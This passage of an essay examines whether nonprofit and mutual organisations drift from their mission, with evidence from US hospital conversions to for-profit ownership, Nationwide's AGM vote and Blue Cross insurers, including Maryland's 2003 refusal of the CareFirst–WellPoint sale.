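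He lost by 532,151 votes to 75,939, or 87.5% to 12.5%, according to Nationwide's *AGM results* (2026). The chairman said that the board's recommendations had "received overwhelming support", but the ballot's design makes it impossible to separate members who trust the board from members who did not read to the bottom of the page. If 87% of voters had used the Quick Vote again, only about 80,000 people would have filled in the ballot line by line, and nearly all of them would have backed him. Fewer people probably used the Quick Vote this time, because ShareSoc was urging members to avoid it, and in that case his share of the line-by-line votes would be lower. Many of those who did use it may also have meant to support the board.

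About 618,000 Nationwide members voted, just under 7% of the more than nine million who were eligible and up from 4% the year before. Coventry Building Society's *AGM results* (2026) show a similarly low turnout of 4.93%. A conversion that needs half of the investing members to vote would fail at these levels, unless the prospect of a windfall raised turnout. Members' lack of interest now helps to protect the reserves from carpetbaggers, but it also leaves the board accountable to few people if it drifts from the society's mission while the society stays mutual.

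## Nonprofit hospitals in the United States

The American nonprofit hospitals that sold to investor-owned chains were mostly small and short of money, unlike the large, profitable building societies that converted, so windfalls are a much less likely explanation for the sales. Hospitals are also useful for studying organizations that never convert, because nonprofit and for-profit hospitals have competed in the same cities for decades. Researchers can check whether a nonprofit behaves differently when its rivals have shareholders.

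### What a hospital owes for its tax exemption

Early American hospitals were charities that ran on donations, and federal law has exempted charities from income tax since 1894. *Corporate behavior when running the firm for stakeholders* lists six conditions that a hospital must meet today to be exempt. It must run an emergency room open to everyone, regardless of ability to pay. It must draw its board from the community, keep its medical staff open to qualified doctors, and accept any patient who can pay, including those covered by Medicaid or by Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65. The last two conditions require it to spend its surplus on facilities and patient care, and on medical training, education and research.

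In return, the hospital pays no tax on its profits or property. It can also receive tax-deductible gifts and borrow cheaply by selling tax-exempt bonds.

None of the six conditions sets an amount of free care, so a hospital that gives away 1% of its services can qualify as easily as one that gives away 10%. Since 2010 federal law has also required a written financial assistance policy and a regular assessment of local health needs, but no minimum amount of free care. A separate 1986 law requires almost every hospital with an emergency room, for-profit or not, to treat emergencies regardless of payment, so the emergency room condition only adds a reason to keep the emergency room open.

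### Why nonprofit hospitals sell

Between 1970 and 1995, about 330 of some 5,000 nonprofit hospitals became for-profit, according to Cutler and Horwitz. Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, counted 180 government and nonprofit hospitals that became for-profit between 1984 and 1995, and 148 for-profit hospitals that became government or nonprofit. The closeness of these two numbers suggests that competition does not simply favor investor ownership.

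*Hospital Ownership Conversions* (Sloan, 2002) reports that the number of community hospitals in the United States fell from 5,830 in 1980 to 4,956 in 1999. The review includes case studies of 16 hospitals that changed ownership in the mid-1990s. All but one were in financial trouble or expected to be. Nearly all said they could not compete for contracts from managed-care insurers, which steer patients toward chosen hospitals. Those that became for-profit also wanted to raise money from shareholders. Few of the hospitals wanted to change their mission.

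The nonprofit's own trustees initiated most sales to for-profit owners. They could not expect a windfall like the one Halifax members received, because the non-distribution constraint stops them from sharing the sale price, which typically goes to a charitable foundation. The hope of better pay under the new owner is a weak motive for executives, since Lewellen and colleagues found that insiders leave after takeovers.

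Trustees may still have sold too cheaply. In another study that Sloan describes, buyers who converted hospitals to for-profit ownership earned returns well above their cost of capital on average. The researchers could only roughly account for buyers' contractual promises, such as keeping up charity care, so the true returns may have been lower. A board that is running out of money is also in a poor position to bargain. Some hospitals would have closed without a sale, so comparing them with healthy nonprofits does not show what difference the sale made.

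### Deaths after conversion

Picone and colleagues found that Medicare patients admitted one or two years after a hospital converted from government or nonprofit to for-profit ownership were about nine percentage points more likely to die within a year of admission than patients admitted to the same hospital five or more years before conversion. For patients admitted three or more years after conversion, the risk had returned to its earlier level. The study covered 73,503 admissions between 1984 and 1995 at 3,645 hospitals, 133 of which converted, and adjusted for patients' age, diagnoses and ability to look after themselves.

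Employment followed a similar path, reaching its lowest point one to two years after conversion and then recovering a little. Wages fell sharply in the year of conversion, much faster than employment, which suggests that the hospitals lost skilled staff in particular. Operating margins ended up six percentage points higher. Picone and colleagues think the new owners may have cut too deeply, seen the results and reversed some of the cuts.

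Mortality had not been rising before these hospitals converted, so the increase does not appear to continue an earlier trend. The disruption of changing owners does not seem to explain it either, because 81 hospitals that left for-profit ownership had no similar increase.

But a nine-point increase is very large, and it is based on few patients. The proportions reported in the study imply that only about 200 of the 73,503 admissions fell in the first two years after a conversion, so nine points is roughly 18 extra deaths. The margin of error runs from about two points to 17. A second version of the analysis, which compares hospitals within the same area, puts the increase at 12 points, of which about five remained after three years.

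Sloan, who worked on both studies, found no increase in deaths when he used different data. He examined 419,000 hospital stays by patients over 65 with one of five common diagnoses, at 1,215 hospitals, between 1988 and 1996. Forty-nine hospitals converted to for-profit ownership. The others had no conversion date, so Sloan assigned each a random one to compare outcomes before and after.

| | Converting hospitals | Other hospitals |
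|---|---|---|
| Patients who died in the hospital | 8.2% → 7.6% | 8.7% → 7.5% |
| Patients who developed pneumonia as a complication | 3.8% → 5.0% | 4.2% → 4.2% |
| Average stay | 8.5 days → 7.0 days | 8.7 days → 7.5 days |
| Operating margin | 1.5% → 8.5% | 2.2% → 2.3% |
| Average number of beds | 303 → 128 | 337 → 338 |

Sloan's raw comparison may be misleading because he had data from after conversion for only 35 of his 49 converters. Much of the apparent loss of beds probably comes from comparing different hospitals. Picone and colleagues followed the same hospitals over time and found that converters lost only about 4% of their beds. After Sloan adjusted for differences in patients and hospitals, he found no change in deaths in the hospital, but pneumonia complications rose by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points.

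The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Sloan could count only deaths in the hospital. After conversion, hospitals shortened patients' stays and transferred more patients to other hospitals, with the transfer rate rising about four percentage points against an average of 10%. Sloan's count for a converted hospital would miss a patient who died a week after a transfer. In Picone and colleagues' data, the increase in mortality was smallest at 30 days, when it was about three points and could have been due to chance, and largest at one year. They had expected this pattern because a profit-seeking owner has good reason to avoid deaths on the ward, which outsiders can easily trace to the hospital, and less reason to pay for careful planning of care after discharge.

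*Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction*, a more recent study, shows a similar pattern among heart attack patients. A slightly smaller share of patients died during their first stay at for-profit hospitals than at nonprofit ones (6.26% against 6.53%), but a larger share were hospitalized again within 30 days. The study compares hospitals by type of owner and does not follow hospitals that converted from one type to another, so differences in the hospitals' patients and locations may explain some of the gap.

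### Conversions after 2003

In the main study of later conversions, published in 2014, Joynt, Orav and Jha compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 that did not, over the two years before conversion and the two years after (Becker's Hospital Review, *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn't mean lower quality, study finds*). Margins rose by 2.2 points at the converters, which had started lower, and by 0.4 points at the others (The Incidental Economist, *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*). Mortality and scores on standard quality measures did not change meaningfully. Jha told the Harvard Gazette that for anyone who wants to improve hospital care, for-profit or nonprofit status is "a distraction" (*Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health*, 2014).

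Joynt and her co-authors also covered the first two years after conversion, when Picone and colleagues found extra deaths, so a short follow-up cannot explain why they found none. The later period of their study might explain it. By the 2000s Medicare was publishing quality figures for individual hospitals, and consumer groups were comparing them, so an owner who cut too many nurses ran a greater risk of exposure. The difference could also be due to chance, because the earlier result was based on few patients.

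Better margins are the most consistent finding in these studies, but they are weak evidence of commercial conduct. *Changes in Hospital Performance after Ownership Conversions* (2003) found that margins also rose when hospitals converted to government ownership. A hospital that changes owners when its finances are at their worst will often recover under any new owner, and one that closes instead is no longer counted in the averages.

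### Charity care as a measure of mission

Investors may also want good care, since a hospital with a bad reputation loses patients. Free treatment for people who cannot pay is closer to a charity hospital's purpose, but it is harder to measure.

Most researchers measure a hospital's charity by its uncompensated care, which is charity care plus bad debts. They convert the bills to costs, because hospitals' list prices are far above what treatment costs them. If a hospital writes off a $10,000 bill for a stay that cost it $4,000, that counts as $4,000 of uncompensated care. But bad debts include bills the hospital tried hard to collect, so a hospital that sues poor patients and collects nothing can look as generous as one that never billed them. The total also depends on how many uninsured people live nearby, which hospitals don't control.

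Thorpe and colleagues (2000) used this measure to study conversions between 1991 and 1997, and Sloan reports their figures. When nonprofit hospitals became for-profit, uncompensated care fell by about a ninth, from 5.3% of revenue to 4.7%, or about $400,000 per hospital. When public hospitals became for-profit, it fell by nearly half, from 5.2% to 2.7%, or about $800,000 per hospital. Most of the public hospitals that converted were small and rural, and the researchers worried that uninsured people there could lose access to a hospital, as California Healthline's *Uncompensated Care Linked to Hospital Profit Status Changes* reported. The difference between public and nonprofit hospitals makes Picone and colleagues' results and Sloan's harder to interpret, because both studies put government and nonprofit converters in one group.

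Hadley, Gray and Collins (2001), in *A Statistical Analysis of the Impact of Nonprofit Hospital Conversions on Hospitals*, studied only hospitals that were nonprofit before converting and found almost no lasting difference. They compared 105 hospitals that converted between 1985 and 1994 with 278 nonprofits that never converted but were likely to, according to a statistical model. In the five years after conversion, the number of Medicaid patients grew about 11 percentage points a year more slowly at the converters. It had already been growing about 10 points more slowly before they converted, so conversion is very unlikely to have caused the gap. From 1993 to 1996, emergency visits, births and Medicaid admissions changed by similar amounts in both groups.

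This finding is less reassuring than it sounds, for three reasons. Hadley and colleagues had no figures for uncompensated care, so they used substitutes such as Medicaid admissions. Nearly 45% of the converted hospitals had changed ownership in 1985 or 1986, so a hospital that cut its free care once and kept it low would show no further change by the mid-1990s. The comparison hospitals were also not very similar to the converted ones, since only 32% had an emergency department, compared with 72% of the converted hospitals.

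Sloan looked at patients under 65 and found that converted hospitals admitted more people with Medicaid or no insurance than before. For-profit buyers had chosen hospitals with relatively few such patients, but did not turn them away after the purchase. However, his data cover only admitted patients, and emergency rooms and outpatient clinics provide much charity care. Joynt and her co-authors also found no fall in the proportion of poor patients, but they counted only people on Medicare, who are all insured. They had no reliable measure of charity care and said they could not rule out a decrease.

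Free care probably falls a little when a nonprofit hospital converts. It does not fall further partly because many of these hospitals gave little to begin with. A study of 15 conversions in Florida, summarized by Hadley and colleagues, found low rates of uncompensated care both before and after. The terms of sale can also matter. When for-profit chains bought three teaching hospitals, the contracts reserved money for teaching and charity care, and case studies found no harm to medical education. All three hospitals were doing well financially at the time, so it is not known whether those commitments would have been kept in a bad year.

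### What state laws reveal about conversion

A selection problem affects the whole literature, because weaker hospitals are the ones that convert. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the Darden School of Business that whatever people believed about nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, "you could find data to confirm it".

He and two colleagues tried to solve this problem in *Corporate behavior when running the firm for stakeholders* by using state laws that make conversion harder. About half the states have such laws. The researchers scored each state from 0 to 3, with a point each for requiring approval from the attorney general, approval from another state agency, and a "certificate of need" for major investments or changes of ownership. The scores changed 29 times between 1990 and 2020, and conversions became rarer where the scores rose. A new law in Ohio,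 for example, has nothing to do with the finances of any one hospital there. If emergency spending also changes with the scores, conversion must be the cause, provided the laws affect hospitals only by blocking conversions. In support of that assumption, the researchers found that the laws had no effect on ordinary mergers or on conversions out of for-profit ownership.

The sample has 5,064 hospitals that were all government or nonprofit at the start, and 509 of them converted between 1991 and 2019. Besides spending less on emergency rooms and Medicaid patients, converted hospitals had fewer intensive care beds for non-surgical patients and more for surgical patients, who are more profitable. They were also less likely to offer social workers. Converted hospitals invested more in years when health care stocks did well, while nonprofits invested more where the number of uninsured people was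 growing. Patients were less satisfied after conversion, though this result comes from ordinary comparisons that do not use the laws. In areas with only one hospital, medical costs rose after conversion but deaths did not.

The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. A moderate increase (one standard deviation) in the likelihood of being for-profit is associated with a $55,000 fall in emergency spending per bed, but the average hospital spends only about $40,000. The researchers point out that the estimate reflects hospitals whose sale depended on the law, and that these were probably in deep trouble, but even a hospital in deep trouble cannot cut more than it spends.

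Hospitals' total profitability did not rise significantly after they converted from nonprofit to for-profit, because they lost donations and grants and had to pay tax. Other studies may have found higher profits because they used operating margins, which exclude much of the lost income and added tax. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that the public gets about as much community benefit from nonprofit hospitals as it pays for through tax breaks and grants.

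Hospitals also cut the services that the tax exemption had required of them. This suggests that nonprofit hospitals keep their emergency rooms open partly because they would lose a valuable exemption if they closed them, and their managers need not be any kinder than those at for-profit chains. The exemption protects a hospital's mission, but only for the short list of services it requires.

### Nonprofits with for-profit neighbors

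Most nonprofit hospitals never convert to for-profit status. *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan 2000) examines what motivates them, using a change in what California paid hospitals for treating the poor. Under the state's version of a federal program, a hospital received extra money once more than 25% of its patients had low incomes. A hospital at 22% therefore had a strong reason to attract a few more low-income patients.

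Public hospitals hardly responded, because local governments cut their subsidies as the new money came in. Private hospitals could keep the money, and they drew Medicaid patients away from public hospitals. Nonprofits did this as readily as for-profits, and Duggan concluded that nonprofit managers were "no more altruistic" than their for-profit counterparts. Virtually none of the several billion dollars paid out in the first five years went into additional medical care, according to the NBER Digest's *Federal Spending Brings No Extra Care* (2000), and the health of the poor did not improve.

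These nonprofits were treating more poor people because it had become profitable. This raised their share of patients on Medicaid, a common measure of how well a hospital serves its mission. That share is therefore weaker evidence of charity where Medicaid pays generously. In 2017, Medicaid payments covered on average 87% of hospitals' costs of treating Medicaid patients.

*Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (Duggan, 2000) compared nonprofit hospitals in different parts of California. Those in areas with many for-profit hospitals pursued the new payments more aggressively than those with few for-profit rivals. Differences in the nonprofits' finances did not explain this, and Duggan concluded that nonprofits imitate the for-profit hospitals they compete with.

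Duggan's evidence on boards is less convincing. Nonprofits in for-profit areas had more doctors on their boards, as for-profit hospitals did, and Duggan took this as a sign that the nonprofits had become more interested in profit. Sloan thought they might equally have been trying to keep their medical staff from leaving. Herpfer and his colleagues found the opposite pattern when hospitals became for-profit. After conversion, a hospital's board was 37.5 percentage points less likely to include a doctor and 26.8 points more likely to include someone with a business or law degree. It is odd that new for-profit owners elsewhere removed doctors from boards if having them there meant a turn toward profit in California.

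Billing records offer another test. Medicare pays a fixed amount for each case based on the diagnosis, so a hospital earns more if it records a more serious illness. This practice, called upcoding, ranges from more careful record-keeping to fraud. Silverman and Skinner (2004) examined cases of pneumonia and other respiratory infections. In an earlier version of their study, which covers 1989 to 1996 and is cited by Sloan, the share of these cases that hospitals placed in the most expensive category rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed nonprofit, 23 at hospitals that stayed for-profit, and 37 at nonprofits that converted to for-profit.

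Nonprofits upcoded much more when they faced more competition from for-profits, but for-profits billed the same way whether or not they had nonprofit neighbors. This pattern is consistent with nonprofits imitating for-profits, though it may not extend far beyond pneumonia. Sloan tested a wider set of diagnoses and found no increase in upcoding after conversion, and Picone and colleagues found no increase in what Medicare paid per stay.

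Horwitz and Nichols examined which services hospitals offer in a 2009 article that developed from their working paper *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?*. In markets with more for-profit hospitals, nonprofits were more likely to offer profitable services and less likely to offer unprofitable ones, but their operating margins were no higher. Their margins should have been higher if they had fully adopted their rivals' aims. Horwitz and Nichols thought the pattern fitted hospitals that want to treat as many patients as they can and choose their services to fund this. On this reading, the nonprofits kept the same aims, but competition left them less money to subsidize unprofitable services.

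These results do not necessarily contradict those of Capps and colleagues and of Garmon, who found that competition did not reduce charity care. Those two studies measured how much competition a hospital faced, whereas Duggan, Silverman and Skinner, and Horwitz and Nichols measured how many of its competitors were for-profit. A nonprofit with five nonprofit rivals faces plenty of competition but has no for-profit hospital nearby to copy. Competition from for-profits may therefore do more to make hospitals commercial than competition in general, which may have little effect.

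For-profit chains prefer to buy and build where well-insured patients live, so the nonprofits already there may have been more commercial before any chain arrived. Nobody has fully ruled out this alternative explanation. Duggan's study is partly protected from it because he measured how hospitals responded to a new payment rule, but a hospital in a prosperous suburb may differ from one in a poor district in many ways that his data do not record. Most of this evidence compares one place with another, so it shows commercial conduct more clearly than mission drift, which is a change over time.

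Herpfer and his colleagues found extra emergency visits at nonprofits near hospitals that became for-profit, which suggests that some of these nonprofits then did more to serve their mission. The law on emergency care may have given them little choice about treating these patients, but they could have closed or shrunk their emergency rooms and apparently did not. Hadley and colleagues looked for similar effects within five miles of the converting hospitals they studied and found a significant increase only in births.

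### Legal form or market setting

Differences between for-profit and nonprofit hospitals may partly reflect their local markets rather than their ownership. In a 1994 study that Sloan cites, Norton and Staiger found that the differences came from where the for-profits chose to locate. McClellan and Staiger (2000) compared deaths among elderly heart patients and found that the nonprofits' advantage shrank by about half when they compared hospitals in the same county. The remaining gap was small compared with the enormous variation among hospitals of the same ownership type. In one city, a poorly performing hospital's mortality rate improved after a for-profit company bought it.

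Gaynor and Vogt (2003), in *Competition Among Hospitals*, found that nonprofit hospitals charged less than for-profit ones but added a larger markup to their costs. They also simulated a merger of two hospital chains in California and found that its effect on prices depended more on local competition than on ownership. In Los Angeles and San Diego, where patients had many other hospitals to choose from, prices barely changed. In San Luis Obispo County, where the merger created a near monopoly, prices rose by up to 58%, and they would have risen almost as much if the chains had been nonprofit.

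*Private Equity in the Hospital Industry*, a 2025 study of hospitals that private equity firms bought, found no significant change in inpatient prices or in the kinds of patients treated, and no increase in deaths, but patient satisfaction fell. The new owners cut medical staff at first, though staffing later recovered. Cuts to administrative jobs and pay lasted, especially at hospitals that had been nonprofit, which fits the idea that higher costs absorb part of a nonprofit's surplus.

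The evidence that legal form matters comes mainly from unprofitable services and staffing. The best of it is *Corporate behavior when running the firm for stakeholders*, because its method deals most directly with the problem that the hospitals that convert tend to be weak ones. Thorpe and colleagues' figures on uncompensated care also support the case, as does *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, a recent comparison of hospitals in markets with similar levels of concentration. Nonprofits provided a somewhat larger share of uncompensated care, and 54% of their nurses said staffing was unsafe, against 71% at for-profits. Fewer of the for-profits were large, rural or major teaching hospitals, so ownership may not explain the whole gap.

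*Patients as Stakeholders* (Buck, 2026) argues that for-profit hospital companies should owe a duty to their patients as well as to their shareholders. This would give their patients some of the protection that the nonprofit form is supposed to provide. But the record of nonprofit hospitals suggests that a broad duty would change less than a specific one. Their general obligation to serve the community did not stop them from upcoding or pursuing subsidies, but they did keep services named in the tax rules that hospitals cut after converting to for-profit status.

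A hospital's market predicts its prices, billing and pursuit of new payments better than its legal form does, and nonprofit hospitals' convergence with for-profit ones in these commercial practices is well documented. Legal form still makes a difference to the provision of emergency rooms, care for Medicaid patients and other services that lose money, though a modest one at many hospitals. The evidence since 2003 gives little reason to prefer either kind of owner on patient deaths.

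## Blue Cross health insurers

Blue Cross plans, the nonprofit health insurers that American hospitals began to set up in the 1930s, were pricing like commercial insurers long before any of them changed its legal form. The order of events is clearer than for hospitals. Commercial rivals arrived in the 1940s, the plans changed their pricing over the next four decades, and conversions began in 1993.

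### One price for everyone

Maryland's charitable hospitals founded their plan in 1937, when patients who could not pay threatened to ruin them. Like the other early plans, it had a social purpose as well as a financial one. Two practices came to define that purpose. Under open enrollment, a plan accepts anyone who applies, however ill. Under community rating, it charges sick and healthy people the same price. (Sister organizations called Blue Shield, which covered doctors' fees, did much the same.)

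Commercial insurers at first stayed out of health insurance because they expected that mainly sick people would buy it. Blue Cross plans got around this by signing up whole workplaces, where most people are healthy. Commercial insurers then entered the market with experience rating, which sets each customer's price by that customer's expected claims. By 1950 they had 45% of the market, according to Thomasson (2002), in *Did Blue Cross and Blue Shield Suffer from Adverse Selection?*

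Suppose a plan covers 80 healthy people, who cost it $100 each a year, and 20 sick people, who cost it $600 each. Ignoring overheads, it needs $20,000, so it charges everyone $200. Each healthy member pays $100 more than they cost, and that $8,000 lets each sick member pay $400 less than they cost. Then a rival starts examining applicants and offers the healthy ones a policy for $120.

| Healthy members who stay | Total members | Cost of their care | Price for each member |
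|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | $20,000 | $200 |
| 30 | 50 | $15,000 | $300 |
| 20 | 40 | $14,000 | $350 |
| 0 | 20 | $12,000 | $600 |

Each healthy member who leaves raises the price, which gives the remaining healthy members more reason to leave. Economists call this an adverse selection death spiral. The plan can stop it by charging healthy people about $100 and sick people $600. This would make it more like a commercial insurer, but the sick would also end up paying $600 if the plan kept charging everyone the same price until the last healthy member left. A tax exemption worth $10 a member would replace only $1,000 of the lost $8,000.

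### Drift without conversion

By 1959 only 28% of 78 Blue Cross plans relied on community rating alone. The others used experience rating for at least some large employers, and about a fifth of all plans required it for every large group.

Thomasson used a survey of 2,260 families' medical spending in 1957 to test whether the plans had attracted sicker customers than commercial insurers had. Among families insured through a group, average medical expenses were only slightly higher with Blue Cross or Blue Shield ($496) than with a commercial insurer ($460). Among families who bought their own insurance, the averages were $559 and $356, although the Blue Cross and Blue Shield families paid slightly lower premiums and were about as likely to report a chronic illness. Commercial insurers often required a physical examination, while the Blue Cross plans asked only for a written health statement.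 The Blue Cross plans also had to let people who left a job keep their coverage, and those people had the highest expenses.

The Blue Cross policies were somewhat more generous, which may have encouraged people to use more care, but Thomasson doubts that this explains so large a gap. A statistical correction for who chose which insurer gives results consistent with that view, though its key terms were not significant. The data cover only one year, so they cannot show whether a spiral was under way. In the group market, the plans had already begun to price by risk, so the small difference there could mean either that risk pricing had worked or that the danger was never great.

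By the 1980s, the Blue Cross plans and commercial insurers were hard to tell apart in most of their business. *Comparing Blue Cross and Blue Shield Plans With Commercial Insurers* (1986), a report by Congress's audit agency (GAO), found that the plans used experience rating for large groups, which made up most of their customers. Only 29 of the 77 plans still had open enrollment for individuals too young for Medicare, and some of those offered worse policies to people who enrolled that way. In Maryland, these people could buy only the least comprehensive policy. Thirty plans also sold life insurance.

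The plans still covered some people whom commercial insurers would have refused. GAO sent five commercial insurers the details of 129 high-risk Blue Cross customers. Of these customers, 67% would have been accepted by at least one insurer, often at a higher price or without cover for the illness in question. All five would have refused the rest. The plans had picked these cases themselves, so the share may not hold for high-risk people in general. Insurance brokers' answers suggest that open enrollment made a large difference. In Maryland, where the plan accepted applicants all year, brokers would have sent about 2% of high-risk customers to a commercial insurer, compared with as many as 78% in California, where the plan screened applicants. Congress limited the plans' federal tax exemption later that year.

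This is the strongest evidence so far that competition can cause mission drift. Managers in the 1950s had no prospect of conversion and no reserves to distribute, yet they changed their pricing in the part of the market where rivals were taking their customers. But competition was not the only factor, since some plans kept open enrollment for decades while others facing similar rivals gave it up.

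### For-profit licenses and WellPoint

Each plan needs a license from a national association to use the Blue Cross name, and the association had licensed only nonprofits. Blue Cross of California got around this rule in 1993 by staying nonprofit itself but moving much of its business into a new for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and selling about a fifth of the subsidiary's shares to the public. In 1994 the association dropped the rule, so a plan could have shareholders and keep the name. Plans in 16 states converted to for-profit companies during the 1990s and 2000s.

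WellPoint could pay for acquisitions with shares, and it bought the companies that owned the Blue Cross plans in Georgia and Missouri. It merged with Anthem, another owner of converted plans, in 2004, and the combined company is now called Elevance Health.

Managers who wanted to convert said they needed size and capital to survive competition from national insurers, and pay that could attract good executives. Schramm (2001), in *Blue Cross Conversion*, a study for the Abell Foundation, tested these arguments against insurers' accounts for 1997 to 2000. Smaller nonprofit plans had higher profit margins than investor-owned plans. Mergers saved less than managers promised, partly because the merged companies often kept separate computer systems. Investor-owned plans spent a smaller share of premiums on medical care. Schramm urged caution about the averages, however, because the comparison included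 only five investor-owned Blue Cross companies.

### Keeping the value in charity

Value built up by a charity must by law stay in charitable use. When the charity converts, the buyer has to pay what it is worth, and the money has to go to a purpose close to the original one. Without this rule, a nonprofit's directors could get around the non-distribution constraint by selling it cheaply to a company they were about to run. A charity has no shareholders to sue over a bad price, so a state attorney general or insurance commissioner has to enforce the rule. Attorneys general later relied on their authority over charitable assets when they set terms for OpenAI.

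The rule works as an asset lock only if the buyer pays what the plan is worth. If a plan worth $1 billion sells for $700 million, the buyer's shareholders gain $300 million that belonged to the charity, even if the whole price goes to a foundation.

In California, the parent at first argued that it owed nothing because it was still a nonprofit and had not converted. State officials and consumer groups disagreed, and in 1996 the parent gave up its nonprofit status in a deal that endowed the California HealthCare Foundation and the California Endowment with a combined total of more than $3 billion. They are among the largest of the many health foundations funded by such conversions.

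The protection is weaker elsewhere. Anthem's parent in Indiana was a mutual, so when it demutualized in 2001, its policyholders received the value and none went to a foundation. When New York's largest plan, Empire, converted in 2002, the legislature took 95% of the proceeds for the state, largely to raise health workers' pay, and left 5% for a foundation. A legislature short of money may not reliably protect a charity's assets.

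### Maryland refuses a sale

CareFirst owned the Blue Cross plans of Maryland, Delaware and the District of Columbia. In November 2001 it agreed to convert to a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint for $1.3 billion, later raised to $1.37 billion in cash. The money would have gone to foundations.

Schramm had already described a retreat from the mission while the Maryland plan was still nonprofit. The plan had said it no longer wanted to be the state's insurer of last resort. It had left the Medicaid program and stopped offering its Medicare plan with drug coverage, and it was withdrawing a form of coverage that many individuals and small firms used. In 2000 the state gave the plan a premium tax exemption worth about $13 million, along with discounts on hospital bills that exceeded its cost of covering hard-to-insure people by $31 million.

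Competition is a poor explanation for this retreat. CareFirst's reserves were far above the required minimum. Schramm also found little sign that rivals wanted to enter Maryland, where the state set hospital prices, so a new insurer could not bargain for lower ones. Schramm thought the managers were dropping risky customers to attract a buyer. CareFirst refused to take part in the study, so the study lacks its explanation.

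Under Maryland law, the insurance commissioner could approve the sale of CareFirst only if it was in the public interest. The foundations had to receive fair value, and CareFirst's officers and directors could receive none of the assets and no payment from the deal except for continued work. The commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected the sale on March 5, 2003, after more than 100 hours of testimony.

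Price was one ground for rejecting the sale. Independent valuations put CareFirst's worth at $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion, according to the Maryland General Assembly, so the foundations stood to lose at least $330 million. The Maryland Insurance Administration (2003), Larsen's agency, concluded that the auction between WellPoint and another insurer "seemed designed to end in a tie". It also cited a finding that CareFirst could meet its capital needs without a merger.

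Larsen also criticized the directors for barely discussing what giving up nonprofit status would mean, even though the Maryland plan's charter gave it the task of providing insurance at "minimum cost and expense". ThinkAdvisor's *Maryland Rejects CareFirst-WellPoint Deal* (2003) quotes Larsen's statement that the board had "completely failed to recognize the mission of CareFirst as a nonprofit company".

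California Healthline's *Maryland Legislators OK 'Strict Conditions' for Carefirst/WellPoint Deal* reported that the original deal promised executives $33 million if it went through, including $9 million for the chief executive, William Jews. Legislators barred bonuses that depended on the sale, and the companies changed the terms, but Larsen found that the revised retention bonuses still broke the law. Capital News Service's *Maryland, District Battle Over CareFirst's Future* (2003) reported that top executives could have made $119 million, a figure that presumably counts more kinds of payment. Larsen found that enriching them was a key motive for the conversion. His evidence for insider gain is more direct than the evidence in the British cases, where researchers had to infer motives from what directors were later paid.

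ThinkAdvisor's *WellPoint Gives Up on CareFirst Deal* (2003) reported that WellPoint would not appeal. Maryland then passed a law that barred CareFirst from converting for five years, restated its nonprofit mission and limited its executives' pay. According to KFF Health News' *Judge Approves Agreement Allowing CareFirst To Continue To Use Blue Cross*, the law also required CareFirst to replace ten of its twelve Maryland directors with candidates from a committee that state politicians appointed. The national association sued to take away CareFirst's Blue Cross name, then settled.

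Maryland could block the sale of CareFirst, but it could not easily run a company that also served Delaware and the District of Columbia. Regulators in both places objected to the Maryland law. In October 2003 the District's insurance commissioner told CareFirst to ignore it, arguing that Maryland should not control the District's plan. Delaware held a hearing on whether Maryland's restrictions had broken the Delaware plan's agreement with CareFirst, according to Insurance Journal's *Delaware Mulls Dissolving CareFirst Affiliation with Blue Cross* (2004).

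CareFirst did not convert when the five years ended, but it also did not fully resume its old role as insurer of last resort. In 2003 Maryland opened a state-run pool for people insurers had turned away.

Kansas also refused a conversion in this period, and a plan in North Carolina withdrew its proposal, as The Milbank Quarterly's *In This Issue* noted. In a later attempt, Elevance agreed in January 2023 to buy Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Louisiana, a mutual, for about $2.5 billion. Most of the money would have gone to a new foundation and a smaller part to policyholders. The plan's managers argued, as CareFirst's had, that it needed a bigger partner to keep up. Legislators and others in the state objected. The companies paused the deal in September 2023, revived it in December and abandoned it in February 2024, before the policyholders or the insurance commissioner had decided on it.

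### Premiums after conversion

*Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?* (Dafny 2019) examines conversions in 11 states, covering 28 local markets. The data cover employer-provided insurance from 1997 to 2009, according to an earlier version quoted in The Incidental Economist's *For- vs. not-for-profit insurers*. One check compared markets where plans converted with markets where plans tried to convert and failed. Premiums had followed similar paths in both groups before the conversions, so a pre-existing trend probably does not explain what happened afterward.

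On average, conversion had no significant effect on premiums. But premiums rose by roughly 13% in markets where the converting plan had a share of more than about 20%, on policies under which the insurer, not the employer, bears the cost of claims. They hardly changed where the plan's share was smaller. In the markets with large plans, rivals raised their prices about as much as the converted plan did. Better quality is unlikely to explain these increases, because most rivals had not overhauled their business.

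A small plan had to match its rivals' prices whatever its legal form, so conversion didn't affect what it charged. A large plan could have charged more before it converted, but apparently chose not to. Nonprofit hospitals, by contrast, seem to use market power much as for-profit ones do.

The share of people without insurance did not change significantly, but more people enrolled in Medicaid where premiums had risen, probably because some families could no longer afford private coverage. The share of premiums spent on medical care also stayed about the same on average, but Dafny found that spending shifted toward the converted plans' rivals. In a passage reprinted in PNHP's *What happens when not-for-profit insurers convert to for-profit?*, Dafny takes this as a sign that for-profit insurers do more to avoid sick customers. If so, the converted plans were leaving sicker customers to their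 rivals, as commercial insurers had left them to Blue Cross in the 1940s.

Hall and Conover (2003), in *The Impact of Blue Cross Conversions on Accessibility, Affordability*, had been more reassuring. They found little evidence that converted plans had raised prices faster than medical costs, and thought the most visible change was that the plans bargained harder with hospitals and doctors. But many conversions were recent when they wrote, and they used statewide measures, which could miss price increases limited to markets with a large plan.

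Research is divided on whether American life insurers performed better after demutualizing. According to Shiwakoti and colleagues, Jeng and colleagues (2007) found no improvement at companies that converted before 1995. Erhemjamts and Leverty (2010) found that companies converting between 1995 and 2004 became more efficient. Both findings could be right, since the studies covered different companies in different years. Erhemjamts and Leverty also found that efficiency was an important reason for converting, so the companies they studied may have been the ones with the most to gain. Neither result shows whether customers benefited, because an insurer can cut its costs and keep the savings for shareholders.

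### What a regulator can save

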